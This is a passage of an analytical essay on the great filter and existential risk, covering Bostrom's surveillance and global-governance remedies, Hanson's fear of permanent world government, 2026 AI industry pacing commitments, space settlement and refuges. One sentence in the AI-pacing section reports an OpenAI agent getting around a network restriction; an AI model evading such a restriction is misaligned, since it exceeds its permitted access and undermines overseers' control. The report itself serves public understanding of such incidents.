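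Changing minds is more promising when only a few states have the weapon. Bostrom writes that even a nuclear arsenal built for a safe first strike would be less alarming if the rivals felt about each other the way Finland and Sweden do.

His two general remedies are preventive policing and global governance. Policing would have to stop every individual or small group that tried to cause mass destruction, including people who didn't care about punishment. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and alerts officers to anything suspicious. The officers can then question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

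The system would miss some plotters and flag some innocent people. Suppose that 800 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and that the system flags 99 per cent of them and only one innocent person in 10,000. It would miss eight plotters and flag the other 792, along with about 800,000 innocent people, or roughly a thousand for each plotter flagged. Bostrom expects that if attacks had already ruined a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. To have a 90 per cent chance of flagging all 800 plotters, the system could miss no more than one in 7,600 on average.

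Policing at home does little to stop states from threatening one another, and a germ could still come from a single country that refused to monitor its citizens. Bostrom therefore wants a global authority that can overrule governments. It could order states to dismantle their nuclear weapons and send inspectors to check that they had. It could also force a state to police its citizens, even if the state objected that this would violate their privacy.

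He says little about the drawbacks, because he considers them well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion. A world government controlled by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. Technical safeguards could help, such as a system that runs only when several independent bodies agree. But he argues that the machinery must exist before the danger appears, since there may be only days or hours of warning. People would then have to accept the risk of tyranny without knowing whether the weapon would ever arrive.

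In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a reply to an early version of the paper, Hanson argued that we should look for unfamiliar dangers of government as hard as for unfamiliar benefits. He also said he had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. He quoted Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do and noted that nuclear weapons and Kalashnikov rifles are about equally lethal per dollar. This is a good argument against building the Panopticon today, but it is less reassuring about biotechnology, where a single discovery could enable small groups to do much more harm.

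*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that even a very deadly germ would not make mass surveillance necessary. It notes that surveillance does good only if a government uses it to stop the pandemic and doesn't do worse harm with it afterwards. Very good vaccines might stop the pandemic without surveillance.

### When control becomes the filter

Hanson was once about equally worried about too little coordination and too much. He takes a side in *Our Likely Future Filter*, a later post, which calls a stable and restrictive world government the largest part of the filter still ahead. He expects one of four outcomes in the long run:

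1. Fairly free expeditions leave for other stars.
2. A catastrophe is so severe that no new civilisation arises in the half billion years for which Earth can still support advanced life.
3. Expeditions leave, but Earth's government keeps permanent control of them.
4. A world government that never ends keeps everyone at home.

Only the first avoids the filter. Hanson thinks the second is hard to bring about and the third harder still. He expects the fourth because trade and travel are merging the world's cultures while states grow more capable and more intrusive.

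A reader points out in a comment below the post that such a government would have to last half a billion years, the time Hanson allows for recovery from a catastrophe. The post's partial answer is that once there is nothing left to invent, the government need only preserve the powers it has. That removes one cause of change but leaves others, including quarrels among the rulers.

*The Time of Perils* (2025) presents a similar forecast as good news. It argues that several leading theories of international relations imply that humanity, if it survives, will probably unite under institutions that settle disputes and build trust, which would be a reason to expect extinction risk to fall. The two forecasts are compatible, because a union could protect its people while also stopping them from expanding.

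Bostrom wants only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody condemns, and settling other worlds need not be one of them. But a large starship carries as much energy as millions of atomic bombs, and the machines that would build a settlement can copy themselves. An authority that had to stop everyone capable of such acts would have good reason to forbid launching either.

This makes strong control safer as a temporary measure. Suppose reckless actors have a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year. Suppose also that strong control cuts this to 0.1 per cent, but has a 0.2 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent ban on leaving.

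| | Alive and free to expand after 200 years | After 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No strong control | 13% | 2 in a billion |
| Strong control | 55% | 0.25% |

With these invented figures, control is well worth having for the two centuries it might take to build an independent settlement, but over 2,000 years it also nearly always fails, mostly because the control itself becomes the filter.

### Pacing AI in 2026

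The AI industry in 2026 was a test of whether rivals could restrain themselves without a world government. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The usual difficulty with acting alone is that a careful company that stops may hand the lead to a less careful one.

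On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would match this commitment and that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta soon implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary.

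On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit called it voluntary and legally unenforceable. The Associated Press reported the same day that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The next day Google announced a new frontier model, though it restricted access at first. On 4 October, according to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force".

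Companies have paused work when their own systems misbehaved. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got around a network restriction on 20 September. OpenAI was reacting to a visible scare of its own, and none of the joint commitments limited how fast companies could develop AI.

If each of the six signatories had a 90 per cent chance of keeping to a slowdown, the chance that all of them would do so would be 53 per cent. But six companies with enormous data centres are much easier to watch than 180,000 biologists, so if restraint fails with these companies, it is unlikely to work for technologies that need only a small laboratory.

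Before these events, the researcher Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that he didn't support voluntary pauses by AI companies and saw a stronger case for binding international controls closer to "crunch time". Bostrom's worry about timing is a reason not to wait, because international agreements can take decades, while the time between a clear danger and the last chance to act may be very short. The evaluators and auditors promised in September would be useful on either view, since a binding agreement would need experienced inspectors from its first day.

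### Less damage per trigger

Filtered air, respirators and early detection of new germs all reduce the share of attacks that succeed. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi names three things that could stop competition from pushing the world into a future that almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong cooperation among many states, and a strong advantage for defence. Protective measures like these contribute to the third, which is the only one that doesn't require rivals to agree or obey.

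Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. It can help even if every possible technology will eventually exist, because the risk depends on how long a weapon exists before the defence against it. Suppose civilisation has a 2 per cent chance of ending in each year of that gap. Over 30 years, the chance would be 45 per cent. Delaying the weapon by ten years and bringing the defence forward by ten would shorten the gap to ten years and cut the chance to 18 per cent.

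Some choices about which technologies to develop are easy. Bostrom would have scientists avoid biological weapons and any way of cooling the planet that a single person could use. He would promote disease monitoring and methods for finding secret weapons programmes. The choice is harder when the same work can both protect people and harm them. Machines that write DNA help vaccine makers as well as attackers, and he advises only thinking twice before speeding up their development. People must also guess which inventions will be dangerous before those inventions exist.

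The principle fails if destruction keeps its advantage however advanced technology becomes. Delay could then only give people time to find another remedy, perhaps by moving some of them elsewhere.

### More separate settlements

Suppose a civilisation has three self-sufficient settlements, each with a one in six risk of destruction per century. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same century is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 0.46 per cent. But some dangers, called common-cause risks, can strike every settlement together. If half of each settlement's risk (one in twelve) is common to all three, the chance of losing everything rises to about 8.4 per cent.

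| Settlements | All lost in one century | All lost within 1,000 years, if nobody rebuilds | All lost within 1,000 years, if survivors rebuild each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17% | 84% | 84% |
| Three, independent risks | 0.46% | 59% | 4.5% |
| Three, half the risk common | 8.4% | 68% | 58% |

Settlements with independent risks protect a civilisation very well, provided that survivors resettle the places they lose. If the settlements share a common risk, even a hundred of them would still face an 8.3 per cent chance of total loss per century. Their value therefore depends mostly on which dangers can spread between them. A supervolcano affects only one planet, and quarantine can stop a germ because it has to arrive on a ship. Distance may not stop an artificial superintelligence, since a radio signal crosses millions of kilometres in minutes, though Al Globus hopes in The Space Review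 that this much vacuum might hold one back.

### Deudney's case for staying home

Deudney believes that settling space would create more danger than it removed. Perkovich (2022) quotes his advice to "stay home; bring our planet into better order" and leave later generations a firm base. Deudney still supports uses of space that protect the Earth or help to control nuclear weapons.

On the figures above, if half the risk is shared by every settlement, three settlements cut the chance of losing everything from 16.7 to 8.4 per cent per century. Expansion stops being worthwhile as insurance if it adds a new danger to everybody of about 9 per cent per century, such as a war between worlds that leaves no survivors.

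Nobody has a good estimate of that danger. Globus complains that *Dark Skies* never quantifies anything or compares each threat with the same threat in a future without settlements. When he makes the comparison himself, he finds that settlement makes humanity safer against most threats. He thinks plentiful resources and the fragility of space habitats would discourage war, but he concedes that it's impossible to say whether settlement would make war more or less likely.

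He has a better answer to the fear that threats from space would push Earth towards totalitarian government. The best-known totalitarian states faced no greater outside threats than Britain, France or Switzerland, which stayed free. North and South Korea were very similar countries in similar circumstances, yet only the North became totalitarian.

Timing favours Deudney's argument, because settlements provide insurance only once they can survive alone, while some military dangers in space already exist. *An Inflection Point for Space*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes his description of near-Earth orbit as "the utility room of our crowded planetary apartment building". It also reports a Pentagon official's view that American and Chinese attacks on each other's satellites are the most likely way for a conventional war to turn nuclear. But those satellites are there whether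 or not anyone settles Mars, so the danger is a strong reason to limit weapons in orbit but a weaker one to give up colonies.

The Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* extends Deudney's worry to the whole universe. It draws on evolutionary biology and international relations to argue that spreading out could make humanity's annihilation more likely. But to destroy a widely spread civilisation entirely, a war would have to reach settlements that were still moving apart, many of them light years away.

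Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* addresses Deudney's fear of wars between worlds and opens with Kant and Alexander Hamilton, who both wanted lasting political unions. If settlements joined a union from the start, there would be fewer independent powers to fight each other. But this would also bring back Hanson's problem, because a union of all worlds might decide that nobody else should leave.

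Keeping everyone on one planet for several centuries would also require enforcement. Governments would need much of the control that Hanson fears, and they would have to give it up at the end of that period.

### Refuges on Earth

A sealed refuge underground or on a remote island would cost far less than a town on Mars, and the people inside could walk out into breathable air when the danger passed. However, because the refuge would be on Earth, the disaster might still reach it.

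| Danger | Refuge on Earth | Independent settlement elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear winter | Good, with about ten years of food | Good |
| Engineered germ | Good if people are already inside | Good if it quarantines arrivals |
| Mirror bacterium | Safe inside, perhaps with no way back out | Good |
| Hostile AI | Poor | Poor |
| Permanent world government | Poor | Depends on the distance |

People who enter a refuge only after the alarm may bring the germ in with them. Suppose a germ spreads unnoticed for 30 days, and a permanently occupied refuge changes its whole crew once a year. There is an 8 per cent chance that the last change fell within those 30 days and let the germ in. If two refuges changed crews six months apart, at least one would always have made its last change before the germ began to spread.

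Crews in submarines and at Antarctic stations already live apart for months at a time, but nobody has equipped them to rebuild a society. Another reader of Hanson's post doubts that people will ever pay for this kind of insurance on an interstellar scale, arguing that if they were willing to, they would have colonised the deep ocean by now. The objection applies to refuges too, but they are still the better investment for the next few decades because they could be ready long before any settlement could survive without Earth.

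### Has every strategy already failed?

Shulman's *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012) argues that if a large filter lies ahead, plans like these have probably failed already. He begins with a story philosophers use as a puzzle about decisions, in which a man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had always expected to meet him. Similarly, if a future filter is large, its size already reflects whatever civilisations usually do to escape it. If we adopt a plan, that is evidence that civilisations like ours adopt it, and almost all of them failed.

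The share of civilisations that adopt a plan, multiplied by the plan's chance of leading to expansion, can't exceed *b*, the share that expand. Suppose that *b* is at most 10⁻¹¹. If one civilisation in a hundred tries the plan, the plan's chance of success is at most one in a billion. For a plan to have an even chance, no more than about one civilisation in 50 billion could have tried it, and knowing about the great filter is far more common than that.

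The reasoning is sound if such a filter exists, but that doesn't mean we should give up. The filter limits expansion, so a plan may still save billions of lives in a civilisation that never expands. The filter may also be mostly behind us. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a huge filter lies ahead and that nothing we do will help against it. A measure that would otherwise halve a one in six risk still lowers the overall risk by 7.5 percentage points. When deciding what to do, we can largely ignore the case where our choices make no difference.

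*The Great Filter isn't magic either* argues that a future filter has to work through some real cause, which we can study directly. If nuclear war ended 99.999 per cent of civilisations, we should expect signs of it, and each year without a nuclear war makes that figure less likely. Twenty findings that each halved the odds, or 20 bits of evidence, would reduce odds of a million to one in favour of a late filter to about one to one. The post also asks whether the people who run the world take the great filter seriously. If they ever did, and this had been very hard to achieve, humanity might be unusual in the way that Shulman requires.

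The evidence builds up more slowly if the filter acts slowly. If the filter kills half of the remaining civilisations every year, 20 quiet years provide 20 bits of evidence. If it takes 10,000 years to end 99.999 per cent of them, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent, and we would need 12,000 quiet years to collect the same 20 bits.

In *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest escaping an unpredictable filter by choosing humanity's strategy at random. But they recognise that if every civilisation did this, the random choices might be what destroys them. In a summary of the proposal, the solution is a "meta-random" strategy, which presumably means that whether to choose at random is also left to chance.

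The silence is also a problem for choosing a strategy at random. If one strategy in a thousand worked and 100 billion civilisations chose at random, 100 million would have succeeded. Randomness could save us only if almost no other civilisation had thought of it, which is Shulman's condition again. And if the filter is behind us, choosing at random would mean giving up our best judgement for no benefit.

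### Which risks should come first?

Hanson wrote that the larger the remaining filter, the more carefully humanity should try to avoid disasters. *The Great Filter isn't magic either* suggests that belief in a future filter should also shift effort towards the dangers whose size is most uncertain. Suppose the estimated risk of nuclear war is 10 per cent. If a thorough study raised this to 20 per cent, war would become a worse candidate for the filter, because the estimate would now be reliable and far too low to explain the silence. If a study lowered it to 5 per cent by finding facts that everyone had missed, war would become a better candidate, because there might be more such facts.

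Suppose danger A ends 20 per cent of civilisations, and we are sure of the figure. We think danger B ends 4 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that it ends practically all of them. On direct evidence the risk from B is about 5 per cent, so A should come first. The lack of any sign of other civilisations then raises our estimate of the risk from B, by an amount that depends on how strong the past filter was.

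| Chance that the past filter explains the silence | Risk from A | Risk from B, given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 5.1% |
| 10% | 20% | 13% |
| 1% | 20% | 52% |

B overtakes A only for readers who think there is less than about a 5 per cent chance that the past filter explains the silence. Readers persuaded by Sandberg and colleagues are near the top of the table and should rank dangers by direct evidence. Those who accept the self-indication assumption are near the bottom. They have reason to put engineered germs ahead of asteroids, whose risks astronomers know fairly well, and to worry about permanent bans on expansion, for which there is hardly any evidence.
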